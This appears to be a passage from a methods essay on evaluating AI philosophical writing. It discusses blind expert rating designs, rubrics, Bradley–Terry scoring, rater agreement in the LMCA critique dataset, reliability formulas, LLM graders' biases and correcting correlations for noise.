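Before the rating starts, an editor who isn't one of the raters should remove anything that reveals an essay's origin but doesn't affect its argument. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) stripped the templates, fonts and layouts from human papers before ten experts rated them alongside AI-generated ones. The editor should likewise give all the philosophy essays the same font and reference style, and turn bullet points into prose. Invented references should stay in, because raters ought to penalise them.

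A computer can then assign the essays to raters at random, with a few constraints. Each rater should read essays from every model, so that a harsh rater lowers all the models' averages about equally. Several raters should read each essay, and no one should rate their own essay. Salinas and colleagues showed each professor all the pairs for one question before moving on to the next. Grouping philosophy essays this way would let a rater think a question through once and then read several essays on it, preferably in random order.

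Some raters may rush or have a chatbot write their answers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a blind comparison of literary excerpts, researchers asked readers to give written reasons for their choices, excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, and ran the reasons through an AI detector to find any written by a chatbot. Detectors can be wrong, so it would be fairer to ask a flagged philosopher for an explanation before excluding their ratings.

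### Grades, rubrics and choices between pairs

A rater can give an essay one overall grade, score it on several dimensions, or compare it with another essay and choose the better one.

An overall grade is quick to give, and it lets the rater decide what matters most in a particular essay. For example, one original idea might outweigh several small mistakes. But philosophers may use the scale differently, so one may give a 7 to an essay that another thinks is just as good but gives a 5. The grade alone also doesn't show why an essay did well.

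A rubric makes the ratings more detailed. The raters in the philosophy study designed one with six dimensions: accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative rigour, philosophical depth and originality, each with descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5. For originality, a 1 meant the answer only restated existing views, and a 5 meant it could advance the current scholarly debate. In a correlation study, researchers could use these separate scores to check construct validity. Logic scores should predict ratings for rigour better than ratings for originality. If they predicted both equally well, the logic tests would probably be measuring something more general than logic.

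The weights in a rubric can affect the result. The overall scores in the philosophy study match an average of the six dimensions, so accuracy, clarity and coherence made up half of the total. GPT-4.5's average lead over the philosophers was 0.50 points on those three and 0.37 on rigour, depth and originality. Its lead on originality alone was only 0.2, so a department that cared mostly about originality might see little difference between GPT-4.5 and the philosophers.

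Scores on different dimensions may also not be independent, because a rater who likes an essay may mark it up on everything (the *halo effect*). In interviews, the philosophy raters denied that AI was original, but in the blind ratings they scored GPT-4.5 above the human writers on all six dimensions, including originality. Perhaps rating blind corrected a prejudice against AI, or perhaps fluent prose raised every score. Meng and colleagues suggest that the rubric left out things the raters valued, such as a willingness to question one's own premises. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

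Raters sometimes do separate style from substance. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, argue against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five raters judged each anonymised debate, picking a winner and scoring the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most dimensions of substance, including evidence and originality, a difference that a single grade would have hidden.

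Having raters choose between two essays avoids differences in how they use a rating scale. *Findings of MEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics explanations, cites earlier research in which raters judged quality more accurately by comparing items than by rating each one separately. Raters can also compare essays on several qualities separately. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators compared pairs of tutoring dialogues on four qualities and could call a pair equal only if absolutely necessary. Salinas and colleagues allowed no ties, reasoning that choices between equally good answers would split roughly evenly across many raters.

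Comparisons give only relative results, so the better of two bad essays still wins. To address this, Salinas and colleagues also let professors flag answers as harmful to a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.5% of answers from the AI systems and 12.1% of those from professors. Philosophers could similarly flag essays whose main argument fails.

The greater difficulty is reading time. The law professors needed about 45 seconds per comparison in testing, but comparing two full essays would take far longer. A faster method is to have each rater read four essays on the same question, grade them, and then rank them. Ranking four essays yields six pairwise comparisons, though these are less informative than six independent ones.

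### From choices to scores

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns pairwise choices into one score for each AI model. It assigns every AI model a strength, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), and the probability that raters prefer A's essay to B's depends only on the difference between their strengths:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. The difference ξ_A − ξ_B equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

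Suppose that raters choose A over B in 15 of 20 comparisons and B over C in 12 of 20, but never compare A with C. The odds that A beats B are 15 to 5, or 3, and ln 3 = 1.10. The odds that B beats C are 12 to 8, or 1.5, and ln 1.5 = 0.41. If we set C's strength to 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is about 1.50. The odds that A would beat C are therefore 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, a probability of 82%.

Simple win rates would be misleading here. A won 75% of its comparisons, B won 17 out of 40 (42.5%), and C won 8 out of 20 (40%). B and C look almost equal only because B was compared with A and C was not. The Bradley–Terry strengths take the opponents into account.

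With more comparisons, usually no set of strengths fits all the results exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable. In the law study, Gemini had the highest strength, followed by the best professor and then NotebookLM. In the essay study, the strengths would replace the average ratings in the second table, and researchers would correlate the strengths with the sub-skill scores.

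The model assumes that a single scale can describe the raters' preferences. If they preferred A to B for its rigour, B to C for its originality and C to A for its clarity, the model could give all three the same strength, which would not show these reasons. It also can't give a finite estimate for an AI model that wins every comparison, so each AI model needs some opponents of similar quality.

### Raters may recognise machine prose

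Blind rating is meant to stop raters from marking an essay down just because a machine wrote it. *Publishing Robots*, by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, argues that a journal referee who would accept an excellent paper shouldn't change that recommendation after learning that AI generated it. Raters who don't know who or what wrote an essay can't make this mistake, but some may be able to tell from the prose that it was AI.

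*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, only slightly better than guessing. Philosophers reading dozens of whole essays from the same few models might do much better, since they could learn each model's style.

Raters who recognise AI essays and mark them down can distort the correlation if they recognise some models' essays more often than others. Suppose newer models score higher on logic and also write less recognisable prose. Raters would penalise them less often, so the logic test would seem to predict essay quality better than it does. If raters instead recognised every AI essay and took one point off each, all the models' averages would fall equally and the correlation would stay the same.

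One remedy is to ask raters who they think wrote each essay. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) included a similar question in the judges' feedback form, about who else had taken part in the debate. The question should come after the rating, so that it doesn't encourage raters to look for clues. Even then the guesses are hard to interpret, since a rater may guess "AI" because the essay is bad. It would be better to have a separate group guess who wrote each essay. Researchers could then check whether the most recognisable models got lower ratings than their sub-skill scores predicted. Salinas and colleagues warned the professors that apparent signs of AI were unreliable but didn't ask them to guess, so it's unclear how often the professors recognised the AI answers.

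Researchers could also have an editor or a language model rewrite all the essays, including the human ones, in one plain style. Rewriting could repair a bad argument or damage a good one, so a philosopher would have to compare the versions. Other raters could grade a sample of the originals. If they ranked the models in much the same order, the ranking probably wasn't due to style.

Length is easier to handle, since researchers can limit it and adjust for it. In the law study, longer answers did better even though the prompts had limited the models to the professors' usual range. Salinas and colleagues predicted the professors' choices from differences in length and six other textual features. An increase of one standard deviation in length (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 65%. The AI systems still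 won more often than these features predicted, which Salinas and colleagues take as evidence that content also mattered. This is plausible, but the features were crude. For example, they measured clarity with a reading-ease formula, which doesn't measure whether an explanation makes sense. Style could therefore still explain part of the remaining advantage. Adjusting for length can also go too far, because a longer answer may have won by covering an important point that the shorter one left out.

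One objection to removing differences in writing is that clear writing is part of good philosophy. A reader can't assess an argument without knowing what its premises mean, and a paper's main achievement is often finding the words that separate two easily confused ideas. If researchers removed every difference in writing, they would also remove some of the philosophical ability they want to measure.

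The objection is right about clarity but not about polish, because confidence and formality, two of the qualities on which Llama outscored human debaters, don't make an argument better. The main analysis should therefore use the models' original essays, apart from the formatting changes, with ratings of the restyled versions as a check. If the sub-skill scores predicted only the ratings of the original essays, researchers would have to find out whether the restyling had just removed polish or had made the arguments less clear.

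### What the AI Philosophy Competition can add

The *AI Philosophy Competition* will probably produce expert judgements sooner than a study designed this way. It aims to gauge AI's philosophical capabilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI’s Philosophical Writing with a Contest*.

Entrants may submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, so they can choose a topic that suits their model, generate a hundred drafts and submit the best three. Such selection can put a weaker model ahead, as the example with ten essays showed. A good entrant may also combine several models or design a long process of criticism and revision. The prize would then reflect that process as much as any one model's ability.

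Human guidance makes the results even harder to interpret. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein describes how he and Anthropic's model Claude produced an article published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Claude wrote most of it, but Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. He compares his role to being a "heavy-handed supervisor" of a PhD student. The journal's acceptance is therefore evidence about what Claude can do with an expert's help rather than what it would write from a prompt alone.

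The choice of judges could also affect which essays people submit. *AI Philosophy Competition*, a 4 September post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, called the judges good but noted a skew towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. If entrants therefore submitted mostly technical essays, the results would be weak evidence of how well AI writes on other subjects, such as aesthetics or the history of philosophy.

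The entrants' methodology reports may be more useful for a correlation study than the prizes. If a winning report is detailed enough, researchers could run the same procedure with several models on a fixed set of new questions, without human help or hand-picking. Philosophers could then rate all the essays blind, and differences in the ratings would be much easier to attribute to the models.

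## How far expert raters agree, and why they differ

Sub-skill scores can predict philosophers' ratings closely only if the philosophers largely agree with each other. The most detailed evidence on their agreement comes from LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques. The version in the 2025 paper had 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. The dataset now has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, but the error figures in this section come from the 2025 version unless stated otherwise.

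### How LMCA's experts rate a critique

The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- *Centrality*: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true
- *Clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- *Dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument
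- *Single issue*: whether it sticks to one objection
- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered

One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting someone's moral belief isn't making a moral claim. Three raters gave the critique full marks for centrality, since the derivation would fail if the first premise were a moral claim, but at most 0.1 for strength and 0.05 overall. A better critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it between 0.95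 and 1 overall.

Centrality and strength are often hard to tell apart. Suppose a critique shows that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that doesn't matter much. One rater may take the critique's target to be approval voting itself, and give the critique 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another may take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give the critique 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. The two raters don't really disagree, because both think the critique refutes about a tenth of the case for approval voting. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of the two ratings, which is 0.1 for both raters. An essay rubric could have the same problem if one philosopher marked down a missed objection under rigour and another under depth.

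Cooper and colleagues use two measures of how far a judge, human or AI, departs from an expert. One, the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, depends only on how the judge orders critiques of the same position. A pair in the right order adds no error, a pair in the wrong order adds the difference between the expert's two overall ratings, and a tie adds half that difference. If the expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them would add only 0.02. Reversing the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia, which LMCA's main rater, Emery Cooper, rated 0 and 1, would add 1. The final figure averages these errors over the pairs within each position, then over positions.

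The *custom weighted loss* compares the ratings themselves. With Δ for the absolute difference between the judge and the expert, it is:

loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

If an expert rates a critique below 0.5 for clarity, its score is the average of its clarity and overall ratings. The other ratings are left out because they mean little when a critique is unintelligible.

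Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia highly, giving it 0.9 for strength, 0.9 overall and 1 for correctness. Emery Cooper gave it 0 for all three. They agreed on everything else, so the model's loss was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Another human rater, Chi Nguyen, had a loss of only 0.045 against Cooper's ratings of the same critique.

A judge can do fairly well on absolute error without understanding anything, by rating every critique as mediocre. The average overall rating in LMCA is a little over 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a lower mean squared error than a judge who always gave that average. Ranking error avoids this problem, but it can only use positions with several critiques of differing quality, and LMCA had few of those. For an essay study, the order of the models and the gaps between them matter more than how harsh the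 raters are overall.

### The rating test

Cooper and colleagues measured how well experts agree using the validation set mentioned earlier, which has 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. At first, nobody saw the others' ratings. The raters then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings lasting 7 to 8 hours in total, and continued in writing. They were told to revise a rating only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

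The table shows the custom weighted loss of each set of ratings, measured against the average of everyone's final ratings. Each range runs from the person closest to that average to the person furthest from it.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | Critiques that everyone rated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| People, after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
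| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Even before discussion, every person's ratings were closer to the final average than those of GPT-5, the best model at the time. But on the critiques that everyone rated, the person furthest from the average was only barely closer than GPT-5, and the margins of error were wide. People's first ratings also had lower ranking errors, between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. The margin of error on GPT-5's figure was about as large as the figure itself, so Cooper and colleagues advise against putting much weight on it.

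Comparisons between pairs of raters cover more critiques and don't rely on an average that the raters had already discussed. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 against Emery Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques that they and Cooper both rated, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. So in 2025 the experts agreed with each other noticeably more than the best model agreed with them, though the gap was not huge.

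### What the raters disagreed about

Differences in how raters interpreted the positions caused the most difficulty. For example, one position was a blog post about anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Raters disagreed about whether its main conclusion was that anthropics still matters to pragmatists, or whether this was only one of several conclusions. A critique of the post's pragmatist starting point is more central on some readings than on others.

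The critiques could also be ambiguous, especially those written by language models. These sometimes made a correct point, seemingly by accident, but the next few sentences showed a misunderstanding of it. Raters differed in how much credit they gave for the correct point. Philosophers who rate AI-written essays will probably face this problem often, so their instructions should address it.

Raters also differed over how much background to assume. One position was that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the premise that an act can only be wrong if it is bad for someone. The child selected through IVF would not otherwise have existed, so it's hard to say that the selection was bad for them. Many people find this premise attractive, but it has well-known problems. A rater who takes those problems into account will find the critique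 weaker than one who considers it on its face.

A critique may make a point that is already conceded in the position it criticizes. In one position, the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The objection in the critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choices, so they may learn nothing new from the critique. But the position contains no explanation of why equality should outweigh that right. Four raters rated the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 overall.

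In other cases, the raters had different intuitions. One position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. The objection is that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk, since both have lived under the same constraint for almost their whole lives. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling the raters found the comparison.

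Discussion brought most of the large disagreements down to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Three stayed larger: the disputes about legs and freedom and about relocation, and a case in which the raters kept finding each other's interpretations implausible. Many other disagreements were shallow, often because raters had just misjudged what proportion of a critique's claims were correct, which they easily fixed. Raters sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for gaps of less than 0.3 between strength ratings in the middle of the scale.

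The discussion also gave some support to the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed about how strong the critique was.

### How much to make of this agreement

One reason to expect less agreement among philosophers in general is that LMCA depends heavily on one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and Cooper and colleagues report that she has rated all but 16 of the current 1,461. A model's LMCA score therefore mostly measures its agreement with her, with some checks by others.

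The raters were also colleagues or acquaintances with similar interests, such as decision theory and AI safety. If they share an assumption that other philosophers reject, it won't show up as disagreement in their ratings. A Kantian or a historian of philosophy might rate the same critiques quite differently. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

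The ratings after discussion are particularly weak evidence of reliability, because they aren't independent. One persuasive rater could have moved everyone towards the same mistake. The average also presumably includes each person's own final rating, which makes people look closer to it but doesn't do the same for GPT-5. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of all four is only three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. Discussion can improve ratings by exposing misreadings, but researchers should estimate reliability from the ratings people gave beforehand.

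These problems also affect the ceiling of about 0.85 that Epoch AI reports for a model's correlation with the experts. Suppose each expert rating is a true rating plus unrelated noise. The reliability is then the share of the variance in the expert ratings that comes from the true ratings. If a judge gave exactly the true ratings, their correlation with the expert ratings would be the square root of the reliability. If 0.85 is that square root, the reliability is 0.85² ≈ 0.72, so about 28% of the variance in the expert ratings is noise.

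The "true" rating here is only the average that raters like these would give if they could rate the same critique many times, so it includes any bias they all share. A reliability of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that the ratings are 72% correct. Reliability might well be lower among a more varied group of philosophers.

### Agreement on marks for essays

Philosophers rating whole essays have more to disagree about than LMCA's raters, who mostly judged single objections with a detailed rubric. Good figures on how far raters agree about philosophy essays are hard to find. The closest evidence from philosophy is Drucker and Mahowald's test, in which people agreed only weakly about whether short counterexamples worked.

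Researchers know more about marking in other subjects. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite two older studies. Dracup (1997) found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units of UK psychology degrees, and lower ones for optional units. Laming (1990) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 when pairs of markers graded university exam answers without seeing each other's marks. Laming's figures are probably the better guide to an essay study, since the markers couldn't influence each other.

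If two markers are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the correlation between their marks is the reliability of a single mark. The figure of 0.72 implied by LMCA's ceiling would then be at the top of Laming's range. Averaging the marks of several people raises reliability. With k markers who correlate at r, the reliability of their average is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of three markers' scores has a reliability of 0.73 if their scores correlate with each other at 0.47, and 0.89 if they correlate at 0.72. Three philosophers per essay may therefore be enough to rank essays fairly well, even if any two of them often disagree.

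### How many questions and how many raters

The essay study compares models rather than individual essays, so the reliability of each model's average rating matters most. Even if the raters agreed perfectly, this average would depend on which questions the models answered.

*Generalizability theory* extends the idea of reliability to several sources of error at once. If every model answers the same questions and every rater reads every essay, the reliability of the models' averages is:

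reliability = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mq)/n(q) + σ²(mr)/n(r) + σ²(res)/(n(q) × n(r))]

Here n(q) is the number of questions and n(r) the number of raters. The term σ²(m) is the variance between models in true average quality, which is what the study is trying to measure. The other three terms are sources of error:

- σ²(mq), *model by question*, is large if some models do relatively better on some questions than on others.
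- σ²(mr), *model by rater*, is large if some raters consistently favour particular models. In the invented ratings near the beginning, rater 1 gave models A and B the same average, 7.5, while rater 2 gave A 4.5 and B 6.5.
- σ²(res), the *residual*, is everything else, such as a rater misreading one essay.

The formula has no term for rater harshness or question difficulty because both affect every model equally when all the models answer the same questions and have the same raters.

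Suppose the variances are 1 for models, 0.6 for model by question, 0.2 for model by rater and 1.2 for the residual. A study can afford 18 readings per model. With six questions and three raters, the reliability is:

1 / (1 + 0.6/6 + 0.2/3 + 1.2/18) = 1 / 1.233 ≈ 0.81

Other ways of using the 18 readings give very different results:

| Design | Error variance | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 question, 18 raters | 0.68 | 0.60 |
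| 18 questions, 1 rater for all of them | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 6 questions, 3 raters for all of them | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 18 questions, a different rater for each | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Having 18 philosophers read essays on a single question is a poor use of their time. Extra raters can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of question, so even an unlimited number of them would raise the reliability to only 1/1.6, or about 0.63. Part of that error may come from the particular essays rather than the questions. If each model writes only one essay per question and one essay is unusually bad, every rater reads that same essay.

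The most reliable design in the table assigns each question to a different philosopher, who reads one essay on it from every model. This reduces all three kinds of error by a factor of 18. But no two people read the same essay, so the researchers can't measure how much their raters disagree. A sensible compromise would be to use many questions and have two or three people rate the essays on some of them.

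Researchers would need a pilot study to estimate the real variances. As with the sub-skill tests, reliability would be lower if the models were more alike. If the variance between models were 0.25 instead of 1, the design with six questions and three raters would have a reliability of only 0.52. Researchers can later use the reliability to correct the correlation between expert ratings and sub-skill scores for noise.

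### Noise, or different standards?

Raters can disagree because they make errors, which is one reason to average their ratings. A tired philosopher may overlook a premise, or give a 7 to an essay they would have given an 8 the day before. LMCA provides evidence that such errors matter. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper double-checked most of her ratings in the test, and their average loss against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see ratings from the best AI judges, but felt that they helped little compared with checking again. Much of her initial disagreement with the other raters therefore probably came from oversights rather than a different idea of what makes a critique good.

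But philosophers also have different standards. One may admire an essay that makes a small point precisely, while another prefers one that is original but slightly careless. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led project on marking, attributes many differences between markers to legitimate differences in academic judgement. If this is right, averaging the ratings can hide how much a test's predictive value varies between raters. Suppose half the raters care mostly about rigour and half about originality, and logic scores correlate at 0.8 with the first group's ratings and at 0 with the second's. If the two groups' ratings vary equally and are uncorrelated, logic scores will correlate with the overall average at 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. Logic scores would then look moderately useful for predicting philosophers' ratings in general, even though they are very useful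 for the first group and useless for the second.

If disagreement among raters is noise, it's enough to publish each model's average rating and how reliable that average is. If raters apply different standards, researchers should also publish every rater's individual ratings and calculate the correlation between test scores and ratings separately for different groups of raters. They should define the groups beforehand, for example by area of philosophy, because with few models the correlations will differ between some groups by chance.

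Researchers can partly test which view is right by checking whether disagreements repeat, for instance by having raters score some of the same essays again a few weeks later. If philosophers differed from their own earlier ratings about as much as they differed from each other, most of the disagreement would be noise. If a rater kept preferring one model's essays across many questions, that would suggest a stable standard, which counts as model-by-rater variance in the formula above. Both kinds of disagreement are probably common, since LMCA's raters resolved most of their large disputes easily but were still divided over legs and freedom after hours of discussion. Essay studies should therefore report results by group as well as the average.

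### Can language models replace the experts?

Language models could rate thousands of essays cheaply, which would allow many more questions per model. The best test of how well they mark university essays is the study by Corsi and colleagues. They collected 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them. They tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and tested it on the rest. OpRaise gives these figures for the three models' combined marks:

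| University | Same degree class as human mark | Rank correlation with human marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 63% | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 0.36 |

At Cambridge, the models agreed with human marks about as well as human markers often agree with each other, but at Manchester Metropolitan they agreed less well. The comparison is rough because each assignment had only one official mark and the figures for agreement between humans come from the older studies.

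It isn't clear why the universities differed. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the range of grades was responsible, and that it was narrowest at Cambridge. But Corsi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 8.6 points for Cambridge marks and only 6.8 for Nottingham's. A narrow range also usually lowers a correlation, and Cambridge's correlation was the highest. Without a good explanation, we can't assume that a model that marks psychology essays well at one university will also mark philosophy essays well.

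The models gave too many middling marks. On average, they scored essays that a human had given 75 several points lower, and essays that a human had given 50 several points higher. If the models merely moved every mark towards the middle by the same proportion, correlations with other scores would not change.

The models' bias towards elaborate writing is a more serious problem. They gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, features that had little relation to the human marks. If newer AI systems wrote more elaborately and also scored higher on logic tests, this bias could inflate the correlation between test scores and marks. Human raters can have a similar effect when they mark down recognisable AI prose.

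Using several model graders doesn't solve this. The three models agreed with each other much more than with the human markers, and Corsi and colleagues found that combining their marks didn't reliably improve on the best single model. Averaging removes errors only if they differ between graders. The models made many of the same errors, so their high agreement with each other (0.91 on a common measure of reliability) is weak evidence that their marks were right. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), models similarly gave student essays very consistent scores on repeated runs, but those scores correlated only weakly with human ratings.

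Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, choose the better argument in 13,952 pairs of short arguments on 20 debate topics. When ties were allowed, the best grader, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, matched the human choice in 53% of pairs. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched it in about 47%. The researchers also used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores for the arguments, and the Llama model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores.

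Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.49, which usually indicates moderate agreement. This figure is hard to interpret because they report a kappa of 0.29 for random guessing, which should be roughly zero under the standard formula. The correlation is easier to interpret, but it probably understates how good the models are. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether today's best models could stand in for philosophers.

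The most favourable result comes from English essays written for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), models agreed with an examiner more closely than two examiners agreed with each other, though the essays answered only eight questions. A model can do this even if much of the variance in its marks is unrelated to the essays' true quality. Suppose a single examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.5, so that two examiners correlate at 0.5. A model whose marks correlate at 0.75 with true quality would correlate at 0.75 × √0.5 ≈ 0.53 with each examiner, but 44% of the variance in its marks would be unrelated to true quality. That part could be a bias in favour of polished prose.

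Models seem especially likely to overrate bad philosophical arguments by other models. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers tested Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It scored 29% of the 58 model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, but only 10% of the 42 human-written ones. Part of the difference may arise because Cooper and colleagues, who built LMCA, deliberately included some model-written critiques that AI judges had overrated. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, Qwen scored none of the 100 critiques at 0.9 or higher. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen hadn't just memorised the wording. But its ratings could still reflect the expert's biases.

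For now, philosophers' ratings should remain the criterion, and model graders should only extend them to essays the philosophers haven't rated. Cooper and colleagues give a model the rubric and three expert-rated critiques of a position, then ask it to rate a new critique of the same position. They say the resulting ratings are fairly accurate. An essay study could similarly show a grader several essays on a question with the philosophers' ratings, and have it rate the rest.

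The researchers should then compare its ratings with philosophers' ratings of essays it hasn't seen, separately for each AI system that wrote them. Otherwise a high correlation across all essays could hide a bias towards some systems.

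## Computing and correcting the correlation

The correlation between models' average test scores and their average essay ratings is easy to compute. It's harder to make sure that this is the right correlation for the question, and to work out how far noise and the choice of models have distorted it.

### Comparing models or comparing essays

The study's *unit of analysis*, meaning what each data point represents, should be the model rather than the essay. Researchers could also check whether a single model writes better essays on the topics where it scores higher on the tests, but this correlation could have the opposite sign to the one across models.

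Suppose three models each take an argument reconstruction test on three topics and write an essay on each topic. In this invented table, each cell gives the test score and then the essay rating:

| Model | Famous topic | Less famous topic | Obscure topic | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90, 6 | 80, 7 | 70, 8 | 80, 7 |
| B | 70, 4 | 60, 5 | 50, 6 | 60, 5 |
| C | 50, 2 | 40, 3 | 30, 4 | 40, 3 |

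The correlation is 1 across the models' averages but −1 within each model. The negative correlation could arise if the models had memorised the arguments on famous topics, which would help them on the test but lead them to write stock essays. Someone choosing between the models should pick the one with the highest test score, but using test scores to choose among a single model's essays would select its worst one. Pooling all nine essays gives a correlation of 0.6, which describes neither relationship. Pooling also treats the essays as nine independent data points, although they come from only three models.

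Such reversals also occur in real data. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the example that faster people are generally more accurate on mental tasks, but each person becomes less accurate when they hurry. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that nearly every model tested gave longer answers when it was wrong. That pattern within each model doesn't imply that models with longer answers are less accurate overall.

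Even when both correlations are positive, one can be much stronger. Researchers in machine translation have long used BLEU, a formula that scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU correlated with human ratings at over 0.9 across systems translating into English, but at less than 0.5 across individual segments of text. A sub-skill test could likewise rank models well but be poor at picking out a model's best essays.

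Researchers also have to choose between Pearson's correlation and Spearman's *rank correlation*, which uses only the order of the models. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, explain that an annual translation competition switched from Spearman's to Pearson's in 2014 because many systems were almost equally good, and Spearman's heavily penalised metrics that put them in a different order. However, one extreme system can dominate Pearson's. Using Pearson's for the main result and Spearman's as a check seems reasonable.

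### Correcting for noise

Random errors cause attenuation because they make the test scores and ratings vary more without, on average, changing how much the two vary together. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that reverses this effect:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the ratings)

If the observed correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / √0.48 ≈ 0.72. With measures this noisy, even a perfect relation would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.69.

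The corrected figure estimates how strongly the ability behind the test scores correlates with essay quality. A developer has to work with the noisy scores, so they should correct only for noise in the ratings, which gives 0.50 / √0.60 ≈ 0.65.

The correction can also help rule out noise as the main reason for a low correlation. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. Among the eight reliable tests, the average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.25. Correcting for unreliability raised it only to 0.29, even using the low end of the plausible range for each reliability, which makes the correction as large as that range allows. The tests therefore disagreed mostly because they measured different things. If a similar correction barely raised a low correlation between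 logic scores and essay ratings, more reliable measurement wouldn't make the logic test a good predictor of those ratings.

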